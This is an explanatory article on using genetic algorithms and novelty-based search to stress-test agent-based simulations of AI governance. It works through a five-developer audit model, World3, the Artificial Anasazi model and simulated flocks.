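# Stress-testing simulations of AI governance with genetic algorithms

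## Simulating AI governance, and what a stress test asks

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many actors follow rules and interact to produce an overall outcome. Researchers now build these models to study AI governance, the laws, oversight bodies and company practices that steer the development of artificial intelligence. The actors are AI developers, regulators, insurers and users. The results can depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. A stress test is a deliberate search for conditions under which a policy, or a conclusion from the model, fails. A genetic algorithm can carry out this search by keeping a population of settings for the model and creating new ones by combining and altering those that score best.

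### A small example

A simple simulation might have five AI developers and one regulator. Each month, every developer either does its safety work or skips it, and skipping lets it release its next product sooner. The regulator audits some developers at random and fines the ones it catches skipping. Incidents also happen at random, more often at developers that have skipped safety work. A fine or an incident sets a developer back, and developers that have fallen behind are more willing to skip safety work.

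The developers and the regulator are the agents, and the sentences above are their rules. The parameters are the numbers an analyst sets before a run, such as the audit rate, the size of the fine, the speed gained by skipping safety work and the monthly chance of an incident. Even a model this small soon has a dozen of them. The model's structure is everything the parameters cannot change, including which actors exist, what they can do and the rules they follow. This model has no insurers, and its developers cannot move abroad, whatever audit rate the analyst tries.

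Because audits and incidents happen at random, two runs with identical parameters can end differently. Modellers therefore run each setting several times with different random numbers, and call each run a replicate. In one replicate, an early incident hits the most reckless developer, a careful rival takes the lead, and skipping dies out. In another, the incident hits the careful developer, who falls behind and starts to skip like everyone else. Both patterns emerge from five developers reacting to one another, without any rule that makes them race or not race.

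Working models look much like this. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, one regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 consumer segments over forty months. In one run, the leading developer gained market share until about month 25, when a critical incident reduced its share by 36 percentage points in a single month. The regulator ordered an audit five months later. By month 40, the developer's share had recovered only to about 68%.

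That run used large language models to make the decisions of the developers, the regulator and the funders. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from traditional agent-based models, which encode each decision as an explicit rule or a probability, to models that leave some decisions to a language model that can interpret context and keep a memory. Using language models means running fewer replicates. Dave and colleagues ran fifty per condition with rule-based agents, and ten per condition in their main set of language-model runs.

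### Why simulate a policy at all

A government cannot enact the same AI law fifty times and compare the results. Raimbault and Pumain (2019) argue in *Methods for Exploring Simulation Models* that computer simulation has become a substitute for experiment in the social sciences because intervening in social life is costly, risky and ethically hard to defend. In AI governance, the failures that worry people most have also not happened, so there is no record to use in estimating how often they would occur or how regulators would respond.

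Several recent proposals start from this point. In *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, Paz (2025) calls for a "policy simulation laboratory" that would test a draft rule on simulated large firms, start-ups, academics, open-source communities and public agencies before it is enacted. Paz complains that the European Union's AI Act went through consultation, impact assessment and legal analysis, but no computational study of how firms might adapt to it. The idea comes from Paz's earlier simulation of students dropping out of engineering degrees, in which some combinations of reforms kept students enrolled for longer without reducing dropout. A policy laboratory might catch similar problems in AI rules, but Paz supplies only a template for one, not a working model.

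Most of the proposals are modest about how far their output can be trusted. A companion white paper, *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), argues that simulation is useful for exposing unintended consequences and adaptive responses, not for prediction. Dave and colleagues similarly call their simulation "a laboratory, not a crystal ball". *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) recommends simulating many policy options early in planning, to support decision-makers and never to replace them.

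*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) is more ambitious. Its PolicyCast system, built from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, gives language models only the evidence that existed before a policy decision. It then scores their forecasts of whether the policy passes, which actors it affects and whether each gains or loses. Researchers can check a forecast of whether a bill passes against the outcome, but they have no such record for checking a forecast of how an audit regime would change the odds of a catastrophe.

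### A trillion settings

Dave and colleagues rate each assumption behind their main result as calibrated (they fitted it to outside data), anchored (published work or data support its general shape) or stipulated (they chose it, with a reason but without direct evidence). The incident rate, a base chance of 20% per developer per month, is stipulated. A database of real AI incidents informed the choice, but nobody has measured that rate.

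Numbers of this kind can change a model's results. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) analyses an economic model in which AI labs compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. Gan tries two values for the probability of catastrophe when the labs race at full speed. At 75%, removing the commercial contest before changing anything else closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule on research. At 25%, it closes 69%. No data will settle which value is right, so readers who disagree about it will also disagree about how much the contest matters.

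Trying every combination of parameter values would take too long. Suppose the five-developer model has twelve parameters and the analyst allows ten values for each. The parameter space, meaning all the combinations the analyst is willing to consider, then holds 10<sup>12</sup> settings. With a hundred replicates of each setting and one second per run, a single computer would take about three million years, and a thousand computers would take about three thousand.

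Analysts therefore test only a sample of the possible settings. The simplest method is one-at-a-time variation, which moves each parameter through its range while holding the others at a baseline. Twelve parameters with ten values each then require only 109 settings, counting the baseline once, but the method misses effects that appear only when parameters change together. Suppose a developer skips safety work whenever it gains more by skipping than the expected fine, which is the audit rate multiplied by the fine. If the gain is $3 million, the baseline audit rate is 10% and the baseline fine is $10 million, the expected fine is $1 million and everyone skips. Raising the audit rate alone to its maximum of 25% increases the expected fine to $2.5 million, as does raising the fine alone to its maximum of $25 million. Everyone still skips in both cases, so the analyst reports that neither parameter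 matters. Raising both increases the expected fine to $6.25 million, and nobody skips.

*The Complexities of Agent-Based Modeling Output Analysis* (Lee, Filatova and colleagues, 2015) reports that varying ten parameters one at a time covers 0.25% of the parameter space. The figure comes from treating the parameter space as a cube with the baseline at its centre. Every one-at-a-time point then lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, and in ten dimensions that ball fills about 0.25% of the volume. In twelve dimensions it fills about 0.03%. Even these figures overstate the coverage, since the points lie on a few lines through the ball and leave most of it empty.

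A grid varies parameters together by running every combination of a few chosen values, so it catches the interaction between audits and fines. But a grid with only three values for each of twelve parameters already has 531,441 settings, and three values is coarse. If problems occur only at audit rates between 10% and 20%, a grid that tries 0%, 50% and 100% misses them. Analysts often use a fine grid over two parameters instead and keep the others fixed, which again misses any interaction that involves the fixed parameters.

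Latin hypercube sampling makes better use of a fixed number of points. For a hundred points, the analyst divides each parameter's range into a hundred slices and places the points so that every slice of every parameter contains exactly one. The analyst therefore tests a hundred different audit rates, a hundred different fines, and so on, in varying combinations. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a simulation of rule enforcement, uses 96 such points over seven parameters, with three random seeds per point.

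This is a sensible way to learn which parameters matter on average, but a poor way to find a small region where a policy fails. Splitting each of seven parameters into an upper and a lower half gives 128 combinations, so 96 points cannot cover them all. If a policy fails in one thousandth of the parameter space, 96 scattered points will miss the failure about nine times in ten. Five thousand points would almost certainly hit it, but would miss a region a tenth of that size about three times in five. A genetic algorithm is attractive because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones, and so may do better.

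### Regimes, and what counts as a change in kind

The search should look for regimes, which are regions of parameter space in which the simulation behaves in the same qualitative way. The idea owes a lot to physics, and Bouchaud (2024), in *Navigating through Economic Complexity*, compares regimes to the solid, liquid and gas phases of a substance. A small change in temperature does little well inside a phase, but turns ice into water at the boundary. Bouchaud expects far fewer phases than parameters, which would make mapping the phases feasible, and argues that modellers should do this before they fit a model to any data.

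Agent-based models of the economy provide clear examples. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013) describes a simulated economy in which unemployment stays low as a parameter changes, until the economy suddenly collapses. Bouchaud describes a later result that is relevant to designing regulators. A simulated central bank adjusts interest rates in response to inflation and employment. Stronger responses stabilize the economy up to a point, beyond which they cause crises. An analyst who tested only weak responses would have seen only the stabilizing effect and recommended stronger ones.

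Ray (2026), in *The Evolutionary Dynamics of AI, Politicization, Contestation, and Trust in Science Funding*, simulates scientists, members of the public and a funding agency that uses AI to help review grant proposals. The model shows both an abrupt change of regime and a large change that is only gradual. The abrupt change is in the legitimacy of AI review, measured from 0 to 1, which public acceptance builds up and public rejection wears down. As Ray raises the parameter for how fast acceptance repairs legitimacy, final legitimacy stays at 0 and then jumps to 1. The jump comes at a repair rate of about 0.036 when rejection does little damage, and at about 0.127 when it does a lot. Litigation changes without a shift in regime. When suing is cheap, the share of the public that litigates falls gradually from 97% to about 28% as Ray raises the level of coordination that a lawsuit requires.

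A computer can search for a run that "behaves differently in kind" only if the analyst defines the difference by choosing an output, a period over which to measure it, and a cut-off. In the five-developer model, the analyst might call the result a race when the share of developers that skip safety work over the final year exceeds one half. Ray's criteria are stricter. A run counts as settled at a fixed point only if no variable moves by more than one millionth over the last thousand steps. Ray uses separate tests to identify stable cycles and labels the remaining runs unresolved. One scenario had still not settled after 50,000 steps.

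Cut-offs deserve suspicion because they can make a gradual change look abrupt. When Ray ran 5,000 settings from a Latin hypercube over 37 inputs, the final legitimacy of the agency was below 0.1 in 70% of runs and above 0.9 in the other 30%. The choice of cut-off hardly matters for legitimacy, because any value between 0.1 and 0.9 sorts the runs in the same way. But litigation varies smoothly, so a cut-off of one half would impose a sharp border on it. A genetic algorithm told to find that border would find it, and the resulting "regime change" would be a product of the analyst's cut-off.

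Replicates of the same setting can also end differently. Ray ran one setting a hundred times, changing only the random numbers. Legitimacy recovered fully in 38 replicates and collapsed to zero in 62, so the average is 0.38, which matches none of the runs. Near a boundary, the useful measurement is the proportion of replicates that end in each regime, and a handful of replicates gives a poor estimate of it. Lee and colleagues describe one way to choose the number of replicates, which is to compute the standard deviation divided by the mean for larger and larger batches of runs and stop when the ratio settles. In their example, the ratio falls from 0.42 with ten runs to 0.21 with a thousand and then stays there. They warn that the method is misleading when the mean is close to zero.

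Ray's replicates also show that results can depend heavily on a model's structure. The 38–62 split comes from a version where simulated people copy one another individually. Ray also tried a common shortcut, which redraws the whole population at random after each step. With the shortcut, about one replicate in six ended with an agency that kept processing grants after public trust had gone. With individual copying, none of the hundred replicates did. A search over the model's parameters could not have revealed this difference, because the way chance enters the model is not a parameter.

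### Verification, calibration and validation

A model can "work" in at least three senses. One is verification, which means checking that the code does what its author intended. Suppose that in Ray's model every scientist floods the agency with extra proposals and none refuses to review. If the normal load of proposals is 1, the extra load is 1.5. Human reviewers can handle 1, so the agency keeps up only if AI can handle the other 1.5. The review capacity of fully deployed AI, multiplied by the largest deployment the agency permits, must therefore be at least 1.5. Ray compared this formula with the simulation on a grid of 121 settings, and they agreed on all but one, which lay exactly on the boundary. This is good evidence that the code matches the equations, but it doesn't show whether real scientists would flood a real agency.

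Calibration is choosing parameters so that the output matches data or a stated target. Raimbault and Pumain describe a demanding case, a model of how the first systems of cities formed. No one could estimate five of its parameters from the archaeological record. The modellers looked for values that would produce, after about 4,000 simulated years, a largest city of about 10,000 people and a realistic spread of sizes among the rest. The search took half a billion runs, or about twenty years on one computer. Raimbault and Pumain acknowledge that such a success shows only that the model can reproduce the target. It does not show how often other settings would do as well, or what each parameter contributes.

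Calibration can also be much narrower, and calibrating one parameter does not calibrate the whole model. Dave and colleagues, for example, calibrated a single delay in their simulation, the three months between releases of scores on private tests, to the pace at which leading labs improve their best published results.

Validation means checking that the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. A model too crude to forecast next year's incident count may still be good enough to show that two policies interfere with each other. Dave and colleagues accept that the best evidence would be correctly predicting new real-world data. They place their own evidence below that standard because there is no second AI market in which someone ran the policy differently, a limitation that most models of AI governance share.

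### Evolution inside the model and outside it

Many models of AI races, including Ray's, already contain evolution, which readers from machine learning may confuse with the genetic algorithm used to stress-test them. In Ray's model, a simulated scientist compares payoffs with another scientist and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−λd</sup>), where d is the other's payoff minus the scientist's own and λ sets how strongly payoffs affect the choice. The probability is one half when payoffs are equal and approaches one as the other strategy's advantage grows, so profitable strategies spread. This happens within a single run, while the parameters stay fixed, and is part of the model's assumptions about people.

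A genetic algorithm treats the whole simulation as a black box, supplying parameters and reading the results. It evolves combinations of settings, such as an audit rate of 12% with a fine of $8 million, and selects among them by fitness, a score that the analyst computes from the output of complete runs. The simulated developers gain nothing from a high score. In a race model with evolving strategies, skipping safety work might spread among developers because it raises their payoffs, while a genetic algorithm searches for the fines and audit rates at which that spread begins. An analyst can use both kinds of evolution at once, and λ itself can be one of the parameters searched.

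The fitness score also determines what the search is used for. Lee and colleagues list several uses of genetic algorithms with agent-based models, including calibration, which rewards settings whose output comes close to historical data, and searching for a chosen pattern, which rewards settings that produce it. For a stress test, the analyst rewards failure. In the five-developer model, the analyst might search the permitted ranges for a setting under which incidents become more frequent when the regulator doubles its audits. This could happen because more audits mean more fines, fines set developers back, and developers that have fallen behind are more willing to skip their safety work. If the algorithm finds such a setting, anyone can rerun the model with fresh random numbers to see whether the failure persists. If it finds none, the policy may be sound within the model, or the search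 may have missed the settings that make it fail.

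## Breaking a calibrated model: World3 and the Artificial Anasazi

People were searching for weak points in models long before they simulated AI policy. In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1998) argued that traditional tests work poorly on models with many strongly interacting parameters. Miller instead proposed taking a conclusion that people draw from the model and running an automatic search designed to "break" it.

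Miller tried this on World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that warned of a collapse in population and living standards. World3 tracks worldwide totals for population, capital, agriculture, resources and pollution, which affect one another through feedback loops. It is not agent-based and does not represent individual people or firms. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* explains that the model covers 1900 to 2100 and that its stock of nonrenewable resources can only fall. In the standard run, which uses the default parameters, resources become scarce, industrial output falls, and population then drops sharply.

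A search tries to break a conclusion like this one by changing many parameters at once and keeping the changes that push the output furthest from it. The analyst has to limit how far each parameter can move, because anyone can avert a collapse by giving the model endless resources. If changes smaller than the uncertainty in the data avert the collapse, the conclusion is fragile. Miller's search found small changes with disproportionately large effects and treated them as possible weak points in World3. Miller lists both "validation" and "model breaking" as keywords, but "model breaking" fits better because the search compares World3 with its own standard run, not with the real world.

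### Averting a collapse on paper

Vermeulen and de Jongh had already overturned the same conclusion by hand in 1976. They changed each parameter by a small percentage, noted which ones affected the main outputs most, and then changed several of those together. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) reports that changing three parameters by 10% each from 1975 onwards averted the population collapse.

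The combinations they tried included the amount of capital that industry needs per unit of output, the share of output that people consume, and the average lifetime of industrial capital. Industry grows more slowly if capital produces less, wears out sooner and receives less new investment, and the combined effect compounds over decades.

Their method works when the parameters that matter together also matter separately. It would fail in the earlier example of audits and fines, which mattered only in combination. An automatic search can vary both at once without first showing that each matters alone.

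Even if a search can break a model's conclusion, that conclusion may still describe the most likely outcome. Heath and colleagues ran World3 a million times, drawing the parameters at random from distributions based on the data that the model's builders had used. They generally set a parameter's standard deviation at 15–20% of its default value if it rested on intuition or a single source, and at 5–10% if it rested on three or more sources. The size of the simulated population was very uncertain. Its standard deviation peaked at about 1.5 billion people, compared with a peak population of about 7 billion in the standard run. But more than 95% of runs produced nearly identical trends, and runs without a collapse were rare. Of the 100 population curves that Heath and colleagues plotted, two rose slowly until 2100.

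Small changes can therefore avert the collapse, although randomly chosen changes seldom do. The two exercises are not quite comparable, because Vermeulen and de Jongh changed their parameters partway through the run, in 1975, while Heath and colleagues held theirs fixed throughout. Heath and colleagues also assumed that errors in different parameters are independent. If the builders of World3 misjudged several features of industry for a common reason, those errors would occur together more often than in the million runs, and a future without collapse would be less rare.

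*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted the parameters of a later version of World3 to match recent data. The model still overshot and collapsed, with most of its peaks higher and a few years later. The lifetime of industrial capital, which is also in Vermeulen and de Jongh's combinations, was among the parameters that changed most.

Some of this stability comes from the model's structure. Heath and colleagues note that World3 has no explicit sector for renewable resources, which makes some kind of collapse nearly certain. Varying the parameters can't test that omission, whether through a million random runs or a guided search. They also note that an ordinary exponential curve would match population and industrial output to date, so a good fit to the past is weak evidence that the model has the right mechanism.

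### How a genetic algorithm works

The Artificial Anasazi model is closer to the simulations used for AI governance, because it is agent-based and its results vary by chance. Its agents are households of the ancestral Pueblo people, whom archaeologists used to call the Anasazi. They grew maize in Long House Valley, Arizona, and left around 1300. The simulated households farm, store food, move, have children and die out. Researchers compare the number of simulated households in each year with an estimate from archaeological remains.

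Stonedahl and Wilensky (2010), in *Evolutionary Robustness Checking in the Artificial Anasazi Model*, used a genetic algorithm both to calibrate this model to the archaeological record and to stress-test it. The stress test searched for small changes to the calibrated values that made the simulated history differ as much as possible from the archaeological one. The two uses differ only in whether the algorithm minimizes or maximizes that difference.

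The first step is encoding, which puts each setting into a form that the algorithm can cut up and recombine, often a string of binary digits. Suppose an analyst of the five-developer model allows sixteen audit rates, from 10% to 25%, and sixteen fines, from $10 million to $25 million. Four binary digits can represent any number from 0 to 15, so eight digits can hold both parameters. In the string 1110 0001, the first half stands for 14 and the second for 1. Adding these to the minimum values gives an audit rate of 24% and a fine of $11 million.

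The algorithm starts with a population of settings, usually chosen at random, and scores each one by running the model. Stonedahl and Wilensky used 30 settings per generation and ran the model 15 times with each. A setting's fitness was its average error over those runs, where error is the distance between the simulated and archaeological histories.

Next, the algorithm chooses parents by tournament selection. It draws a few settings at random from the population, and the one with the best score becomes a parent. If each tournament draws three different settings from a population of 30, the two worst can never win, but a middling one sometimes will, if the other two score worse. This is useful because a middling setting may contain one very good value that the current best settings lack.

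Parents then produce new settings by crossover, which combines parts of two parents. Stonedahl and Wilensky's algorithm did this with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise copied a parent unchanged. Finally, mutation makes small random changes. At a mutation rate of 0.05, each binary digit has a one in twenty chance of flipping.

The table shows one crossover and one mutation in the five-developer model. Skipping safety work gains developers $3 million, and the analyst is looking for settings that deter them from doing it. The score is the expected fine minus that gain, so a positive score means that skipping loses money on average.

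| Setting | String | Audit rate | Fine | Expected fine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1110 0001 | 24% | $11m | $2.64m | −0.36 |
| Parent B | 0001 1101 | 11% | $23m | $2.53m | −0.47 |
| First child | 1110 1101 | 24% | $23m | $5.52m | +2.52 |
| Second child | 0001 0001 | 11% | $11m | $1.21m | −1.79 |
| First child after mutation | 1010 1101 | 20% | $23m | $4.60m | +1.60 |

Crossover cuts both parents after the fourth digit and swaps the second halves. Neither parent deters anyone, but the first child combines A's high audit rate with B's high fine and deters everyone. The second child gets both low values and will probably lose its next tournament. Mutation then flips the second digit of the first child, which lowers the audit rate to 20% and makes the score slightly worse. Mutation often does harm, but it is necessary because crossover only rearranges existing digits. If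 every setting had a fine below $18 million, the fifth digit would be 0 in all of them, and crossover could never turn it into a 1.

The example also shows why the score has to reflect partial progress. If the analyst had scored only whether developers skip, both parents would have scored the same as the worst setting in the population, and the tournaments would have chosen among them at random. A genetic algorithm has no advantage over random sampling until some settings score better than others.

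The cycle of scoring, selection, crossover and mutation then repeats. Stonedahl and Wilensky ran it for 100 generations, which comes to at most 3,000 settings and 45,000 runs of the model. The coarse three-value grid described earlier would need nearly eight million runs at 15 replicates per setting.

Even 45,000 runs can be too many for a slow model. *Automatic Tuning of Agent-Based Models Using Genetic Algorithms*, an early study of the method by Calvez and Hutzler, calculates a search's running time by multiplying the number of settings per generation, the number of generations, and the time needed to score one setting. With 20 settings, 100 generations and ten minutes per score, a search takes nearly two weeks. Calvez and Hutzler tried training a neural network to predict the scores without running the model, but the results were poor and they set the idea aside. Spreading the runs over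 several computers is simpler, because the settings within a generation can be scored independently.

Stonedahl and Wilensky also produced BehaviorSearch, a program that runs searches like theirs on models written in NetLogo, a popular language for agent-based simulation. The analyst supplies the parameters, their permitted ranges and a measure of the output, then chooses a genetic algorithm or a simpler search method.

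### Twelve changes of up to 10%

For the stress test, Stonedahl and Wilensky let twelve parameters each vary by up to 10% from their calibrated values. The average error was 930.6 at the calibrated values, but the genetic algorithm found a setting within these limits that raised it to 3,918.6, more than four times as high. An earlier analysis had varied five parameters one at a time and raised the error by at most 50%.

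The parameters probably interact, because population growth compounds. Larger harvests, longer lives and more births each add households, and the added households have children of their own. The totals alone do not prove interaction, since the error rose by about 320% and twelve separate increases of up to 50% each could add up to more than that. Either way, the one-at-a-time analysis badly understated how large the error could get.

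A 10% error is also easy to make, because no one can work out from ruins and pollen how long these households lasted, or how many children they had, to within a tenth. The calibrated model's match with the archaeological record therefore depends on setting the parameters more precisely than the evidence allows.

But the stress test doesn't measure how likely the extreme setting is. Suppose the largest error occurs only when all twelve parameters lie in the most harmful tenth of their ranges. If every value in a range is equally likely and the parameters are independent, the chance of that is one in a trillion. A million random runs would almost certainly miss that setting. A genetic algorithm can reach it because it keeps each change that increases the error while it looks for the next.

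For the same reason, an analyst can't estimate the likelihood of failure by counting how many of the algorithm's runs failed. Later generations concentrate in whichever region scores best, so by the end of a successful stress test nearly every run may be a failure, even if failures occupy a minute part of the parameter space. The analyst needs random sampling, which Heath and colleagues used with World3, to estimate how much of the space fails. Estimating how likely failure is in reality also requires evidence about which parameter values are plausible and whether bad values tend to occur together.

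### The score decides what the search finds

Stonedahl and Wilensky repeated the stress test with the same model and the same 10% limits but a second measure of fitness, and the algorithm found settings at which the population declined and died out. An analyst who had used only one of the two measures would have formed a different picture of how the model fails.

This is partly because a simulated population can exceed the historical one by as much as the farmland will support, but can fall short of it only until it reaches zero. A search for the largest possible error will tend to favour a population boom, even when extinction is equally easy to produce and more interesting. The same problem would arise in a model of AI incidents. If an analyst rewards distance from a historical rate of two incidents a year, a setting that produces ten incidents scores much better than one that produces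 none, and the search may never find that a policy can suppress incidents entirely, or suppress the reporting of them.

Calvez and Hutzler found the same dependence in a model of ants that gather food. An ant that finds food leaves a chemical trail on its way back to the nest, and other ants follow it. Two parameters control how quickly the chemical spreads and how quickly it evaporates. With a spreading rate of 40 and an evaporation rate of 15, the ants used up their three food sources one after another, but with rates of 60 and 20, they collected food from all three at once.

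Calvez and Hutzler used a genetic algorithm to maximise the food that ten ants brought home between steps 100 and 200 of the simulation. The best setting had a low evaporation rate of 8.1%, and the ants used all three food sources at once. But when a source ran out, the old trail lingered and the ants were slow to move on. The chosen measure did not penalise this delay, though one based on the time needed to collect all the food would have.

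A score taken only at the end of a run can also miss temporary behaviour. Lines of ants form partway through a run and later disintegrate, so a final score would not detect them. A race between AI developers could likewise start, cause several incidents and die down before the month the analyst measures. Calvez and Hutzler suggest measuring temporary behaviour at several points in the run.

The choice of fitness function is still legitimate, but the results depend on it. An analyst can write a score that rewards disaster, or one that rewards a regime the analyst hopes to see, and a good algorithm will find what the score rewards in either case. Trying several scores gives some protection against this, as does rewarding variety instead of a single extreme. Analysts should at least report what the score rewarded and which other failures it ignored.

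### Two oddities in the code

Stonedahl and Wilensky's search also exposed two peculiarities in the program. One involved a parameter meant to control the spread of a random quantity. Because the program cut off part of the distribution, changing the spread also shifted the average.

As a made-up example, suppose the program multiplies each harvest by a random number that is 1 on average, and replaces any negative number with zero because a field can't produce less than nothing. With a standard deviation of 0.5, negative numbers are rare and the average stays very close to 1. With a standard deviation of 1, about one draw in six is negative, and replacing those draws with zero raises the average to about 1.08. An analyst who raises the standard deviation only to make harvests more variable would therefore also make them about 8% larger on average.

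The other oddity was simpler. One of the parameters had no effect on anything, because the code never used it.

A search for extremes is good at exposing such problems. It pushes each influential parameter towards whichever end of its range improves the score, and someone who knows the model will have some idea which end that should be. If greater variability in harvests keeps producing larger populations, the analyst has a reason to look at the code. If a parameter has no effect in the code, the search doesn't push it either way, so its final value varies randomly from one search to the next.

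A haphazard final value is only a clue that a parameter is disconnected, since a parameter that works properly may have little influence. The analyst can test this by changing that parameter alone and rerunning the model with the same random numbers. If the code uses the parameter, some detail of the output will usually change, so if two runs at opposite ends of the range give identical output, the parameter is probably disconnected.

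These verification failures can easily be mistaken for findings. An analyst who varied the unused parameter and saw no effect might have concluded that the Anasazi population was robust to it. In a model of AI oversight, the same mistake could lead an analyst to state confidently that fines make no difference to safety, when the program never charges them.

### Lucky scores and fresh replicates

Every score in a search like this is an estimate from a small number of runs, and some estimates are too favourable by chance. Choosing the setting with the best score therefore partly selects for luck, and this effect is likely to grow as the algorithm tries more settings.

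Suppose that 30 settings all have a true average error of 1,000, and that individual replicates vary around this with a standard deviation of 200. The average of 15 replicates then has a standard deviation of about 52, and the lowest of the 30 averages will typically be about 895. If all 3,000 settings in a full search were equally good, the lowest average would typically be around 820. This bias makes the fit look closer than it is when the analyst is calibrating for low error, and makes the failure look worse than it is when the analyst is stress-testing for high error.

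Stonedahl and Wilensky saw how easily luck can reverse a ranking when they compared two candidate settings for the calibrated model. Over 30 replicates, the first had an average error of 891.4 and the second 945.3, so the first looked clearly better. Over 100 replicates, the first averaged 943.1 and the second 930.6, which put the second ahead, but by too little to safely call it better. If replicates varied as much as in the made-up example, chance could easily produce a difference of 12.5 between two averages of 100 runs.

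The remedy is to rerun the winner with fresh random numbers and report only the new average, because including the original runs would keep some of the luck that helped the winner get selected. BehaviorSearch can do this automatically by performing extra runs of each new best setting that do not influence the search. If the analyst reruns ten finalists and picks the best, that is another selection, so the new winner needs another set of fresh runs.

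Luck cannot plausibly explain the main result of the Anasazi stress test, because the error rose by nearly 3,000, many times the bias of about 180 in the example. But luck could easily produce a finding that one audit rate is 5% safer than another, if the finding came straight from the top of a list of search results.

The number of replicates a search needs depends on what it measures. Calvez and Hutzler estimated this for their ant model by comparing small batches of runs with the average of 100 runs. With a single run, the error was about 35% for the food collected between steps 100 and 200, but only 11% for the time needed to collect all the food. With twenty runs, the errors fell to about 7% and 2%. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many runs.

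Calvez and Hutzler compromised by scoring each setting with a single run, then rescoring the whole population with ten runs per setting every third generation. Rescoring was especially important because their algorithm kept its best settings and replaced only a quarter of the population in each generation. Without it, a setting with one lucky score could have stayed at the top indefinitely.

The analyst also has to decide how to combine the replicates into one score. Suppose nine replicates of a setting have an error of 900 and the tenth has an error of 4,000. The mean is 1,210, while the median is 900. The median is arguably the better choice for calibration, because it describes a typical run and a single outlier cannot ruin the score of an otherwise close fit.

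In a stress test, the analyst may be looking for the freak result. A search that scores settings by the median misses any failure that happens in fewer than half of the replicates, however severe. The mean reflects rare failures, but it can also be a value that no run produces, as in Ray's simulation of science funding. The proportion of replicates that fail is usually a better score, but it still needs enough runs. If a setting leads to disaster in one run out of fifty, 15 replicates will show no disaster about three times in four.

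## Searching for every kind of outcome: flocks and Soviet cities

The Anasazi stress test revealed extinction only when Stonedahl and Wilensky added a second score. A third kind of failure would have gone unnoticed until someone wrote a score for it too.

A search that maximises one score also narrows as it runs, until its population clusters around one failure. In the five-developer model, a search for the highest incident rate might find a setting where everyone skips safety work, then use its remaining runs to push the rate slightly higher. It would discard a setting where everyone skips safety work but incidents stay rare, because that setting scores low, although a regulator might learn more from it.

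In *Beyond Corroboration*, Chérel, Cottineau and Reuillon (2015) make both complaints about earlier attempts to break models and add that those attempts stayed close to the calibrated values. Their alternative, Pattern Space Exploration, looks for settings whose outcomes differ from those it has already found, rather than maximising a score.

### Breeding from rare outcomes

The analyst first chooses a few measures of the output and divides each into intervals, forming a grid in which every outcome falls into one cell. OpenMOLE, an open-source platform for exploring simulation models, includes the method and recommends two or three measures. For the five-developer model, the analyst might use the share of developers that skip safety work in the final year and the number of incidents that year. Dividing each measure into three intervals would give nine cells.

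The search starts with random settings. It runs the model with each one, finds the cell for the outcome, and adds one to that cell's count. If the model involves chance, the search runs several replicates and uses the median of each measure. After 60 settings, the counts might look like this:

| | 0–2 incidents | 3–5 incidents | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most developers skip | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| About half skip | 3 | 12 | 0 |
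| Few skip | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The search keeps only one setting for each cell it has reached, so its population now has six members. To choose a parent, it draws two members at random and takes the one whose cell has the lower count. It picks the setting in the top-left cell whenever that setting is drawn, which happens in a third of pairs. It never picks the setting in the top-right cell, because 24 of the 60 outcomes have already landed there. The search chooses a second parent the same way, then produces a new setting by crossover and mutation, as in any genetic algorithm.

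Suppose the new setting leads to few developers skipping and four incidents. The cell for that outcome was empty, so its count becomes 1 and the setting joins the population as a seventh member. If the next new setting lands in the top-right cell, the count there rises to 25, and the search randomly keeps either the new setting or the existing member, since neither has a score.

The method assumes that settings near one with a rare outcome are more likely than most to produce another rare outcome. This assumption is most useful when nearly all random settings do the same thing. *Complex System Exploration with Interactive Human Guidance* (2025) reports that 90.8% of random settings produced a uniform blank in the Gray–Scott model, which simulates two reacting chemicals that can form spots and stripes. In Lenia, a simulation whose patterns can resemble living creatures, only 19.0% did.

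Pattern Space Exploration is a variant of novelty search, which also replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual an outcome is. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes the usual measure, the average distance from an outcome to its nearest neighbours among the outcomes found so far. To compute that distance, the analyst has to decide how many extra incidents count as much as ten more percentage points of skipping. Counting visits avoids computing distances, although the analyst still makes a similar judgement when choosing how wide the intervals are. Counting is also faster, and the number of occupied cells shows how far the search has got.

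The method has no built-in stopping point. Analysts usually stop when new cells become rare, but Chérel and colleagues warn that this can happen either because the model can't produce anything else or because the remaining outcomes come from settings that the search has trouble reaching.

### Flocks with and without a target

Chérel and colleagues first tried the method on a model whose behaviour they already knew. Simulated birds avoid neighbours that are too close, and otherwise turn to match their neighbours' direction and stay near them. Physicists had identified five kinds of behaviour in such models. In a "gas", the birds move independently. The other four are flocks, which can be "solid", with each bird keeping its place, or "liquid", with birds moving around inside the flock. Both types can travel or stay put.

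The model had 128 birds and five free parameters, including how far a bird can see and how sharply it can turn. The three output measures were the size of the largest cluster, how much neighbouring birds drifted apart, and how far the birds travelled. Each search tried 100,000 parameter settings and ran each one 100 times, which made ten million simulations per search. Chérel and colleagues repeated the search ten times.

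They compared it with three ways of choosing settings in advance: a regular grid, a Latin hypercube, and Sobol sampling, which uses a fixed formula to spread points evenly. Each also had up to 100,000 settings and 100 replicates per setting.

Pattern Space Exploration found all five kinds of behaviour and reached more cells than any other method, including many that the others missed. It missed only a few of the cells they reached. The Latin hypercube and Sobol samples had trouble finding large flocks that contracted while moving fast. The grid missed many outcomes in which neighbours drifted apart, most of which every other method found. Pattern Space Exploration was still finding new outcomes late in the search, and the last 5% took nearly a fifth of its budget on average.

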